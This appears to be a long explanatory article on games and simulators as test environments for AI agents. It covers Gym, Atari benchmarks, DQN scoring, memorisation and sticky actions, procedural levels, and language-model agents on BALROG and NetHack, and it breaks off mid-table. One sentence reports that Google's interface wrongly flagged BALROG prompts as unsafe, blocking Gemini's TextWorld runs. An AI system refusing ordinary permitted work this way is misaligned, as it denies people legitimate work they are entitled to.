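# Game engines and simulators as evaluation environments for AI agents

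## What a game environment is and how games came to test AI agents

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly picks an action and observes the result. Games are among the oldest tests for such programs. In *Unity*, Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018) trace the practice to work on chess in 1950 and checkers in 1959. In the 2010s, video games became the standard environments for training and testing agents that use reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Since about 2023, researchers have returned to games to test agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

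### Engine, simulator and environment

A game engine is software that runs a game world. It applies the rules, computes the physics, draws the picture and reads the player's input. Doom and Quake III Arena each have their own engine, while Unity is a general-purpose engine that studios use to build many kinds of games. A simulator imitates some part of the world, such as a kitchen, a road or a shop, so an agent can act in it. Researchers use MuJoCo, which computes how jointed bodies move and touch, to simulate robots. The categories overlap, since a developer can build a simulated kitchen on a game engine.

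An environment is a game or simulator plus a wrapper through which a program receives observations and sends actions. Researchers use these terms loosely. Juliani and colleagues, then employees of the company that makes Unity, use "simulator" for any platform that computes the space where an agent acts, which includes game engines.

Building the wrapper takes work. Even Juliani and colleagues, who argue for game engines as research platforms, concede that no engine comes with the interfaces AI research needs built in. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe three layers for that strategy game: the game program itself, an API (a set of commands that other software can use to start a match, read its state and issue orders), and a Python package, PySC2, which presents the API to a learning agent as observations and actions.

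Some games are hard to turn into environments for AI agents. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) compared seven first-person shooters before choosing Doom for *ViZDoom*. They wanted an engine that would wait for the agent's decision, and they rejected Unreal Tournament 2004 because outside code could neither control its speed nor read its screen directly. They also rejected Quake III, partly because it offered no scripting for new scenarios. Later that year, DeepMind built a platform on the Quake III engine and added its own scripting layer.

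### One move in a maze

Before 2016, each environment tended to have its own commands. OpenAI Gym, a free software toolkit described in *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), gave them a common form based on two commands, reset and step. An example environment is a small maze in which reaching the exit earns 10 points, every other move loses 1 point, and play stops after 100 moves.

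1. The test program calls reset. The environment sets up the maze, puts the agent on its starting square and returns the first observation: walls to the north and west, open to the east and south. This begins an episode, one run from a start state to an end.
2. The agent reads the observation and chooses an action, "east".
3. The program passes "east" to step. The environment finds no wall in the way, moves the agent one square and returns four things: a new observation (walls to the north and south, open to the east and west), a reward of −1, a flag that marks whether the episode is over (it is not), and a slot for extra information.
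4. The agent chooses again, and the loop runs until the flag changes.

Nothing in the maze moves between two calls to step, however long the agent takes. Brockman and colleagues also left the agent undefined in Gym so that researchers could plug in learning programs of different designs. A language model can therefore later play the same game without any change to it.

The theory behind the loop is the partially observable Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (here, every combination of maze layout and agent position), a set of actions A (the four directions), a distribution μ over starting states, a transition rule T, a reward rule R and an observation rule O. Gymnasium is the maintained successor to Gym, and Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, match the two commands to these parts:

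- Reset draws a state s from μ and returns an observation from O(s).
- Step takes an action a, draws the next state s′ from T(s, a), and returns an observation from O(s′) with the reward R(s, a, s′).

In the plain maze, T assigns probability 1 to a single square for each move. If the floor were icy and one move in ten carried the agent two squares, T would assign probability 0.9 to the nearer square and 0.1 to the farther one.

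Gym's single "over" flag did not distinguish between two ways an episode can end, which Towers and colleagues separate. An episode *terminates* when the game reaches an end state, such as the exit, and is *truncated* when the clock runs out at move 100. A learning program has to treat the two differently because no more reward can come after termination, but after truncation it must estimate what the agent would still have earned. Testers also need the distinction because a truncated run doesn't show whether the agent would have found the exit with more moves. Some games need a time limit. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Arcade Learning Environment* that an agent can play the Atari version of Tennis forever by refusing to serve.

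### What the agent cannot see

The agent in the maze receives only four facts about the square it stands on, not the whole map. The maze is therefore "partially observable", meaning that the observation leaves out part of the state. Two corridor squares might both have walls to the north and south, with the exit east of one and west of the other. Their observations are identical, so a fixed rule based only on the current observation must send the agent the wrong way from one of them. An agent that remembers its earlier moves can tell the squares apart.

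For this reason, the theory lets an agent choose actions based on its whole history. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes the history of observations, actions and rewards at time t as h = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, oₜ), and defines the agent's policy as a probability for each action given h. How much of that history an agent can keep is a practical question, and it matters a lot for language models.

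Commercial games hide much of their state from the player. In StarCraft II, a player sees detail only where the camera points, and a "fog of war" covers ground that the player's units have not explored, so scouting is part of the game. A designer can also choose to reveal hidden information. If the maze program printed the full map at every step, the same maze would test route planning but hardly test memory.

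These tests use two kinds of agent. A reward-trained agent is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, come from reinforcement learning, usually in the same game used to test it. In the maze, it might play thousands of episodes while training adjusts its weights to favour the moves that earned more reward. A language-model agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly to choose actions. The model can often read images as well as text. It has broad knowledge from earlier training, and its weights usually stay fixed while it plays the maze.

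### Why games suit testing

A tester can repeat a game under the same conditions, which is rarely possible in a real street or shop. Most environments accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices. In StarCraft II, the two main random elements are weapon speed and the order in which the game updates its units, and setting a seed removes or reduces both. The Atari platform can also save the machine's complete state mid-game, so two agents can start from exactly the same position.

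An agent can memorise a game that repeats exactly. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Go-Explore, a method that did very well at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by memorising sequences of actions that led back to places it had already reached. The paper's environment wraps NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. The paper asks researchers to report the average score over 1,000 episodes on seeds the agent has never seen, and it forbids saving and reloading during the test. Researchers can use a fixed seed to compare two agents on equal terms, but they need unseen seeds to find out whether either agent has learned more than one dungeon.

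Reinforcement learning can need billions of steps of experience, so the main attraction of games was their speed. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, while the emulator that Bellemare and colleagues used reaches 6,000. Doom normally runs at 35 frames a second, but ViZDoom runs it at nearly 7,000 on a single processor core. Several copies of a game can also run in parallel. A language-model agent benefits less from a fast game, because the model usually takes most of the time, but it benefits just as much from parallel copies.

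Failure in a game has almost no consequences. In *DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) contrast this with work on robots, where real time is too slow and the hardware is expensive. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system learning on public roads, which would be inefficient and dangerous.

Game runs can also be recorded exactly. Gym logged every step and reset by default, and it raised an environment's version number whenever the environment's behaviour changed, so that researchers would not compare scores from different versions as if they came from the same game. In a game without randomness, the record can be very compact. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) treats a run as a list of controller inputs, one per frame, which reproduces the whole run when played from the same starting state.

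Another reason to use games is that their designers made them to be hard and interesting for people, so researchers could not tune the challenge to favor their own methods, as Vinyals and colleagues observe. Popular games also have skilled human players to compare agents with. However, the training data of language models may include guides and walkthroughs for these games, which complicates the test.

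### From Atari to StarCraft and NetHack

The Arcade Learning Environment, whose journal version appeared in 2013, gave programs access to hundreds of Atari 2600 games through one interface. Every game outputs a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and accepts the same 18 joystick actions. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied, interesting and created by independent designers, and the console's existing games met all three conditions. They also proposed tuning a method on a few games and then testing it once on others. In their own trials, they tuned on five games and tested on fifty more. DQN, the best-known early agent to learn from pixels, gained its reputation on this platform.

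Atari games are flat, and the player usually sees the whole scene from outside. Three platforms of 2016 moved the agent inside a three-dimensional world:

- ViZDoom gave it a first-person view and nothing but the screen to go on, and let researchers write their own maps, goals and rewards.
- Project Malmo, which Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) presented in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, put a layer on top of Minecraft, a game of exploring and building. Tasks there could range from finding a path to surviving or working with others.
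- DeepMind Lab added richer images and a level whose maze changes with every episode. Beattie and colleagues describe the best strategy for it: explore first, then use the remembered layout to return to the goal as often as time allows.

StarCraft II became a test environment for AI agents in 2017. An agent must compete against opponents, command hundreds of units, and choose from roughly 100 million possible actions at a given moment. Early choices about what to build may not bring any benefit until thousands of frames later. AlphaStar later mastered the game through large-scale training.

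By then researchers had begun to find that adapting existing games limited what they could test. An environment made from Minecraft can include only problems that Minecraft's rules allow. Juliani and colleagues argued for general engines that can produce any kind of world. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) explained how DeepMind had adopted Unity for that purpose.

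The NetHack environment of 2020, by contrast, used an existing game unchanged. NetHack dates from 1987 and draws its dungeons in text characters, which makes it quick to run. It has more than 50 levels and hundreds of kinds of monster and object, and successful games last tens or even hundreds of thousands of turns. It also describes many events in English sentences, which the environment's developers hoped would support research on agents that use language.

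### Question sets, and the return to games

Language models came from a different research tradition, which tested systems with written questions. Typical examples are GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and BIG-bench, a much larger and more varied collection. In terms of the maze example, such a test is an environment whose episodes all last one step: the question is the observation, the answer is the action, and the mark is the reward. This suited systems that produced text and then stopped reasonably well, but it can't show whether a system notices that its third move was a mistake and recovers by its tenth. Researchers still built environments from text adventures in 2018 and 2020, but the headline scores of language models came from fixed datasets.

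The missing steps began to matter when developers started using the models as agents. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts games with static questions about images, noting that a player has to read a changing scene repeatedly and deal with the consequences of each action. Minecraft, which Malmo had wrapped in 2016, was an early choice. Ghost in the Minecraft and Voyager both put language models in control of a Minecraft character in 2023. *BALROG* (2024) likewise reuses the NetHack environment, but for models that had never trained in it.

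The trickle became a crowd in 2025 and 2026. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026 they set their benchmark beside nine other interactive ones, from a test that uses Minecraft alone to one with 34 games. The newer tests differ mainly in what they ask of the agent:

- Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) uses 25 text adventures from the 1980s. Each can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of precise actions, and the model has to manage without outside tools.
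- Ouyang and colleagues assembled 34 browser games with 170 tasks. Their software judges success from the game's internal variables, where several earlier benchmarks relied on another model's reading of the screen.
- *MineExplorer* (2026) returns to Minecraft to test exploration by models that read images.
- Fujinuma and colleagues score how fast an agent finishes, on the argument that completion stops separating good agents once most of them manage it. They pair famous titles with less documented open-source relatives, such as Super Mario Brothers with SuperTux.

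Long public runs of Pokémon belong to the same period, as does ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come with no instructions.

The loop has stayed the same, but the actions within it have become less restricted. A classic environment fixes its list of actions in advance, as the maze does with its four directions. Li and colleagues observe that environments for language models are more open-ended, since the agent acts by writing text or calling a software tool. If a language model in the maze replies with a paragraph explaining why the eastern corridor looks promising, software has to convert that paragraph into "east" before the game can continue.

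## How reward-trained agents learned and were scored in one fixed game

DQN, a reward-trained agent that DeepMind published in 2015, started with no knowledge of Atari games and learned them from the screen and the score. After the equivalent of about 39 days of continuous practice at Breakout, it earned more than twelve times as many points as a professional games tester. As was usual for such agents, its designers scored it in the game it had practised, which limits what we can conclude from the score.

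### From rewards to a policy

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy, its probabilities for each action, so that it can expect a higher *return*. The return is the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the maze from the previous section, reaching the exit earns 10 points and every other move costs 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts two moves from the exit and walks straight there has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If it wastes two moves first, the return falls to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58.

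DQN works with estimates of Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. It then usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The true return only becomes clear later in the episode, so Q-learning, the method behind DQN, uses its own estimate for the next state s′ as a stand-in for everything still to come. After each move it shifts Q(s, a) towards a target:

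target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the move ends the game, there is no future reward, so the target is r.

In this example, the last two squares before the exit are A and B. Every estimate starts at 0 and, for simplicity, each update replaces the old estimate with the target.

1. On the first run the agent moves east from A to B and loses a point. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. It then moves east from B to the exit, and the target for that move is 10.
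2. On the second run it moves east from A again. The best estimate at B is now 10, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is the correct return.

Each run carries the value of the exit back by one square, so a long corridor takes many runs. The agent also has to try moves that its estimates rank lower. After the first run, "east" has a lower estimate at A (−1) than the untried moves (0), so an agent that always followed its estimates would not choose east again until the estimates for the other moves had fallen too. DQN therefore picked a random action some of the time.

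Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table of estimates, so DQN used a neural network to estimate Q from recent frames. According to *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which reimplements DQN, the agent keeps its last million moves in memory and trains on random batches of 32. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without this memory. DQN also computed its training targets with an older copy of the network, because training can become unstable when the targets come from the network's own latest estimates.

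The discount factor determines how far ahead an agent looks. DQN used 0.99 and chose an action every fourth frame, so a reward 100 actions away, or about seven seconds, counted for 37% of its value. OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2, used about 0.99984, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), so a reward about 14 minutes away counted for 37% of its value.

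### Thirty-nine days of Breakout

DQN's designers trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari games. Each network played 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, which is 38.6 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The computer needed much less time, and the 2021 reimplementation cut a full run from 25 hours to 9 on a desktop machine.

The designers regularly paused training to measure the current policy, and at the end they scored the best one in the game it had trained on. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) criticises this practice because it hides unstable learning. In the game Centipede, one method reached a high score early and then could no longer match it, but a report of its best policy would show only the high score.

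Breakout pays a few hundred points for good play and other Atari games pay tens of thousands, so researchers needed a common scale. The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the professional tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalized score was therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1 = 13.27, or 1,327%. DQN's designers called a score of 75% or more human-level, and DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games. It scored 2.5% in Private Eye and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before getting its first reward.

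The percentage depends on the human's score as well as the agent's. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reference player as someone who had practiced for two hours, less than 1/450 of DQN's practice time. Later papers use slightly different reference scores, in which the human gets 30.5 points at Breakout, so DQN's 401.2 points become 1,387%.

A different starting position can change the result much more. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) scored DQN from positions taken from human games. Its normalised score fell from 43% to 7% in Alien and from 70% to −0.5%, slightly worse than random play, in Asterix, but rose from 246% to 685% in Assault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the raw scores. In Assault, DQN earned about 3,330 points from the human positions and about 3,360 from the usual start, so its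 normalised score rose because the human reference dropped from 1,496 to 629. In Asterix, DQN's own score fell from about 6,000 points to 125.

### The cost of harder games

Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which kept it exploring when the game gave no reward. It also learned 32 policies at once that explored to different degrees, and a separate component chose which to use in each game.

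The agent passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames, or about 2.6 years of play, per game. It passed the reference in Skiing last, after 78 billion frames, or 41 years of play. In Skiing, the player must ski downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The agent gets its only reward at the finish, so it has to work out which of its many earlier moves made the run slow. The human reference in Skiing was also unusually strong, about 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score.

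Two years later, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues got the same result with 390 million frames per game, or 75 days of play (*Human-level Atari 200x faster*, 2022). Their agent learned more from each stored move and passed new information between its estimates more quickly.

The strategy games took far more play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, first learned to imitate players from nearly a million human games, according to Scientific American. This step alone put it above 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then set up a league in which copies of the agent played one another, some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent in an early version got up to 200 years of play over 14 days. That version beat two professionals 5–0, but it played only one of the game's three races, against opponents of the same race and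 on one map. The final system had a separate agent for each race, trained for 44 days. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. They also acknowledge that opponents met it anonymously and could not study it over repeated games, so the rating doesn't measure how well it would do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

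OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 mostly by playing itself, and its training adjusted the policy's action probabilities directly instead of using Q-learning. According to OpenAI (2019), it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then played against the public for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of those 7,257 public games. That figure counts 3,140 games that opponents abandoned as wins, and without them the win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

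Even after this much practice, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and its developers had removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. They trained versions with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. These versions reached about the 95th percentile of human players on the new heroes but were improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the match. The game's publisher also kept changing the rules, and after each change the team had to adapt the existing network and train it further.

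### Learning a sequence by heart

An original Atari console has no source of randomness, so an agent can score well by replaying a good sequence of joystick moves without looking at the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it tries and the points each one earned, then replays the best sequence, occasionally inserting a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

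Their remedy was to make the controls slightly unreliable. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action instead. If a memorised sequence needs ten changes of direction in a row, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. An agent that watches the screen can see that a move came late and correct for it. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without these repeats, known as sticky actions, and compared their average scores:

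| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, random repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, and DQN lost very little, so DQN had learned more than a fixed sequence. DQN's original test had used a weaker safeguard, a random number of idle moves at the start of each episode. Machado and colleagues found that Brute-like programs still did well under that rule, because the game stayed predictable after the idle moves. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) adopted the 25% repeats for all its experiments, and the repeats became the default in research software such as Dopamine.

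### Levels the agent has not seen

Sticky actions change the timing of a game but not its content. An agent that handles them well may still depend on the layout of the levels it trained on. To test this, researchers needed games with many new levels that followed the same rules.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward. The game generates each level from a seed, so a tester can train an agent on one set of seeds and score it on another. The game is simple enough that an agent with enough training levels and time learns to play almost perfectly on all levels. So if an agent does well on its training levels but badly on new ones, the game's difficulty can't explain the gap.

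Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even at 16,000. OpenAI extended the test in 2020 with Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost all of them, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

An Atari agent trains on very few levels by comparison. DQN's Breakout score shows how well it plays the original version of the game, but provides little evidence about how the same network would do if someone moved the bricks.

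### What a fixed game can compare

Researchers who used fixed games had a reasonable answer to this objection, which was that they were studying the learning algorithm rather than any one network it produced. On this view, DQN's 49 networks are 49 trials of one method, and the fact that it learned so many different games with the same settings is evidence about the method. Machado and colleagues likewise say the Atari platform is meant to evaluate an agent's general ability *to learn*.

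If the defence is right, the ranking of algorithms should survive small changes to the test, and often it does. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions changed the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a successor that combines several improvements, but left Rainbow ahead. The Brute, however, came first in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions and last in both with them. Two real learning methods also swapped places, by smaller margins. In Space Invaders, an older algorithm with hand-designed features led DQN by 723 points to 673 without sticky actions, but trailed it by 583 to 687 with them.

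Which agent ranks higher can also depend on how scores are averaged. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, had a higher mean human-normalised score than Agent57, at 5,662% against 4,766%. Very high scores in some games raised MuZero's mean, but it beat the human reference in only 51 of the 57 games and did no better than random play in Venture. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also reported a capped score, which counts any result above 100% as 100% and any result below zero as zero. Agent57 scored 100% by that measure and MuZero 90%.

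Tuning is a more serious problem for the defence. Bellemare and colleagues' rule was to tune on a few games and test on the rest, but Machado and colleagues found that later researchers did not follow it consistently. Some chose their settings using all the games, and some tuned them for each game separately. Their scores then partly measured how well they had fitted the algorithm to those games, the same weakness that CoinRun exposes in trained agents.

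A fixed game can support claims about algorithms if the test includes some randomness and researchers keep some games out of the tuning, but not the broader claims people often attached to the results. *GDI* (2021) calls it misleading to claim superhuman performance based on the standard human reference, which is far below the best human play. Some researchers now normalise scores against human world records instead.

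### Reward-trained agents in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work on Atari has tried to reduce how much practice agents need. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames or just under two hours of play, about as much as the human reference player had. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reached 370.6 points in Breakout under this limit, close to DQN's 401.2 with 1/500 of the frames, and beat the human reference in 12 of the 26 games. Kapturowski and colleagues caution that such a short limit encourages researchers to focus on games that are easy to explore. This limit probably rules out any real learning in the hardest games.

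The benchmark is still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) normalises its results with the same random and human scores for those 26 games. World models are networks that learn to predict how a game will respond to an action, so an agent can practise partly on predictions instead of in the game.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues published Dreamer, the best-known agent of this type, in *Nature* in 2025. It was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. A player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground before reaching a diamond, so random behaviour rarely gets close to one. Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and the control of simulated robots, with a single set of settings. It trained a separate network for each task, however,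 so the network that found diamonds could not play Breakout.

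## How a language-model agent plays and how it differs from a reward-trained one

A language-model agent can start playing a game without the long practice that DQN needed, because it reads the goal and the rules. However, its decisions are slower and cost more, and it usually keeps nothing from the game except the text that its software saves.

### One decision in the maze

Software called the harness connects the language model to the environment. In the maze from the first section, one decision works like this:

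1. The harness puts instructions into the context, which is everything the model can read when it makes a decision. Ouyang and colleagues use a fixed template with four parts: the rules of the game, the agent's role and controls, the task, and the format of the answer. In the maze, the task might be to reach the exit in as few moves as possible, and the answer must be north, east, south or west.
2. The harness adds the current observation: walls to the north and south, open to the east and west.
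3. The model writes out its reasoning. It might note that it came from the west and has not yet tried the corridor to the east.
4. The model ends its reply with an action, "east". The harness checks that the game allows this action and passes it to the environment's step command.
5. The environment moves the agent one square and returns a new observation and a reward of −1. The harness adds the action and its result to the context, and the model makes its next decision with a longer record to read.

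Sometimes the model replies with an action that doesn't exist, such as "climb". The harness in *BALROG* then sends the model a message that the action was invalid and makes a default move, such as doing nothing, so that the game can continue.

The reward of −1 matters less for a language-model agent than it did for DQN, whose training used every reward to adjust the network. A language-model agent may receive the reward as text or not at all, and its weights usually stay the same either way. If it avoids a dead end on its second visit, it does so because its context still contains a record of the first.

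### What the agent remembers

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *APPRENTICE*, write the policy of such an agent as

π(aₜ | D, oₜ, hₜᴷ)

A language-model agent's policy gives the probability of each action aₜ given a description D of the rules, controls and task, the current observation oₜ, and a history hₜᴷ of the last K observations and actions. DQN's policy has no D and learns its goal only from the rewards used in training. A tester who wants a language-model agent to avoid the exit can rewrite one sentence of D, but would have to change the rewards and retrain DQN to get the same behavior.

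The number K, which *BALROG* sets to 16 by default, limits what the agent can learn during play. Suppose a dead end in the maze takes 20 moves to explore and leave. By the time the agent is back at the junction, the record of its first choice has dropped out of the context, so the agent may well walk into the same dead end again.

Keeping the whole history would avoid this, but long games produce too much text. A record of one human game of NetHack can take more than 700,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). BALROG's harness therefore keeps old NetHack messages and descriptions of the surroundings but drops old inventory lists and health readings.

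The agent can also store information outside the context, in notes or a log, and look it up later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in NetHack by having GPT-5.6 play series of five consecutive games, with or without a log. In the version with a log, the harness recorded every observation, action and result in a file that the agent could search with code. On a scale where winning the game counts as 100%, the best game in a series reached 24.5% on average with the log and 13.5% without it. The log gave only a modest advantage in the first game, when it held nothing from earlier games, so most of the benefit came from remembering those games. But all five games in a series used the same seed, so the agent may have learned that particular dungeon as well as something about NetHack in general.

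*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests whether such lessons carry over to another game, using five series of Game Boy games. In each series, the agent can explore a training game for any length of time, without rewards or demonstrations, and must then carry out tasks in a different game.

### The two kinds side by side

A trained game-playing network takes little compute to run, and even training DQN can be done on a desktop machine. Language models are far slower and more expensive. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play NetHack one basic command at a time, at an average cost of $4.35 per game. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* ran matches of the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. The winning system, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave about 13 commands a minute and cost $10.54 per game.

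| | Reward-trained agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of skill | Practice in the game | Earlier training on text and often images, plus the instructions |
| What changes during play | The weights during training, usually nothing during the scored test | The context and any saved notes |
| How the goal is given | Through rewards | In words |
| Experience needed | Often millions or billions of steps per game | None in the game, though the training data may cover it |
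| Cost and time per decision | A fraction of a second and almost no money, after expensive training | Often several seconds, and up to several dollars or more per game |
| Typical failures | Rare rewards, new levels, unusual starting positions | Wandering, bad timing, forgotten history, knowledge it doesn't apply |
| What a score measures | How well a method learned this game with this much practice | How well a model uses what it already knows through a particular harness |

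The table describes the typical case. Some language-model agents do train in the game, which changes several of the entries in the right-hand column.

### Six games without practice

BALROG was one of the first broad tests of language models in games that researchers had originally built for reward-trained agents. The models play six games, and each game has a score from 0 to 100:

- In BabyAI, the agent follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball, then pick up the grey key" in a small grid. It scores 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.
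- Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The score is the share of 22 achievements the agent completes, from collecting wood to finding a diamond.
- TextWorld consists of text adventures in which the agent cooks a meal or searches a house. It gives partial credit for subtasks.
- Baba Is AI has 40 puzzles in which the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks around. A puzzle counts as solved or unsolved.
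- MiniHack uses parts of NetHack to build short tasks, such as crossing a maze or fighting in a corridor. It also scores them as solved or unsolved.
- NetHack is the full dungeon game, which can take a person years to master.

The models play each task between 5 and 25 times with different seeds.

BALROG introduced a new progress measure for NetHack because the game's own points are a poor measure of how close a player is to winning. It uses records of human games to estimate how often players won after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level. If one in 50 human games that reached a certain level ended in victory, reaching that level is worth 2%. An agent's score is the higher of its values for depth and experience. An agent that rushes down the stairs with poor equipment gets the same credit for depth as a well-prepared human, so the score isn't the agent's own chance of winning.

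At launch in November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score on text observations, at 32.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 32.3%. Most models scored zero in NetHack, and the best, o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. The Gemini models got 0% in TextWorld without completing a round of testing, because Google's interface wrongly flagged the prompts as unsafe.

The developers also gave models that could read images a picture of the current state along with the text. The models often did worse with the picture, even though it only added information. In Baba Is AI, GPT-4o fell from 33.7% to 18.6% and Llama 3.2 90B from 43.9% to 21.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro barely changed. To test whether this happened because the models had seen too few pictures like these flat, tiled scenes, the developers redrew Crafter with Minecraft's three-dimensional graphics, which are common on the web. Most models did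 worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 37.3% to 25.5%, so unfamiliar graphics were probably not the main problem.

### Knowing about NetHack and playing it

In the most striking failures in BALROG, models did not act on information they had. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food in NetHack, although it correctly described the danger when the developers asked about it. Several models climbed the stairs out of the first level, which ends the game immediately, after explaining in a separate conversation that this was a bad idea. Some died from overeating even though the prompt included a warning against it.

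BALROG calls this a "knowing-doing gap" and tests for it with five questions about NetHack, comparing each model's hand-graded answers with what it did in play. The test is small, and some of the situations never came up in a model's games. The standard prompt may also have widened the gap, because it asked for the next action with no reasoning first. In NetHack, o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, did nearly three times as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

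The short history could also explain other failures. In TextWorld's coin-collecting game, models wandered through rooms they had already searched, and GPT-4o found the coin only once in 20 attempts. The shortest route to the coin was 20 steps long, but the model could see only the last 16 observations.

NetHack scores have risen a lot since then. Fox and colleagues report that the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, played by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.61%. That score is the best of five games, not an average, so it isn't directly comparable to o1-preview's 1.57%. A fairer comparison is the best single game at launch, which ended on dungeon level 3. Fox and colleagues' own agent reached 25.66% in its best first game, before its log held anything from earlier games.

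On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt. The run, described in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026), took 37,140 game turns on a public server. The agent could look things up while it played, including in the game's source code. Kenny still considers NetHack a useful test because a model can explain a danger well and then walk into it. The win shows that a current model with good tools can avoid this mistake often enough to finish the game, but three attempts are too few to show how reliably it can do so.

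### Both kinds of agent on the same tasks

BALROG tests only language models, so it can't compare them with reward-trained agents. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tests both on 37 small grid tasks covering navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalisation, and cooperation or competition with other agents. Each task has four difficulty levels with 25 test seeds per level, and the published results cover 31 configurations and 108,550 episodes.

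The scores resemble the human-normalised scores for Atari, but with a program in place of the human. A score of 0 is the return of random play, and 1 is the return of a hand-written solver that can query the exact state of the grid.

The reward-trained agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy. Berseth trained a separate PPO network for each task and difficulty level, 148 in all. Each practised for 2 million steps and saw the grid as small grey images. The commercial language models had no practice and read the grid as text. Berseth also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, training it further to copy the solvers' moves.

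| Agent | Practice on these tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
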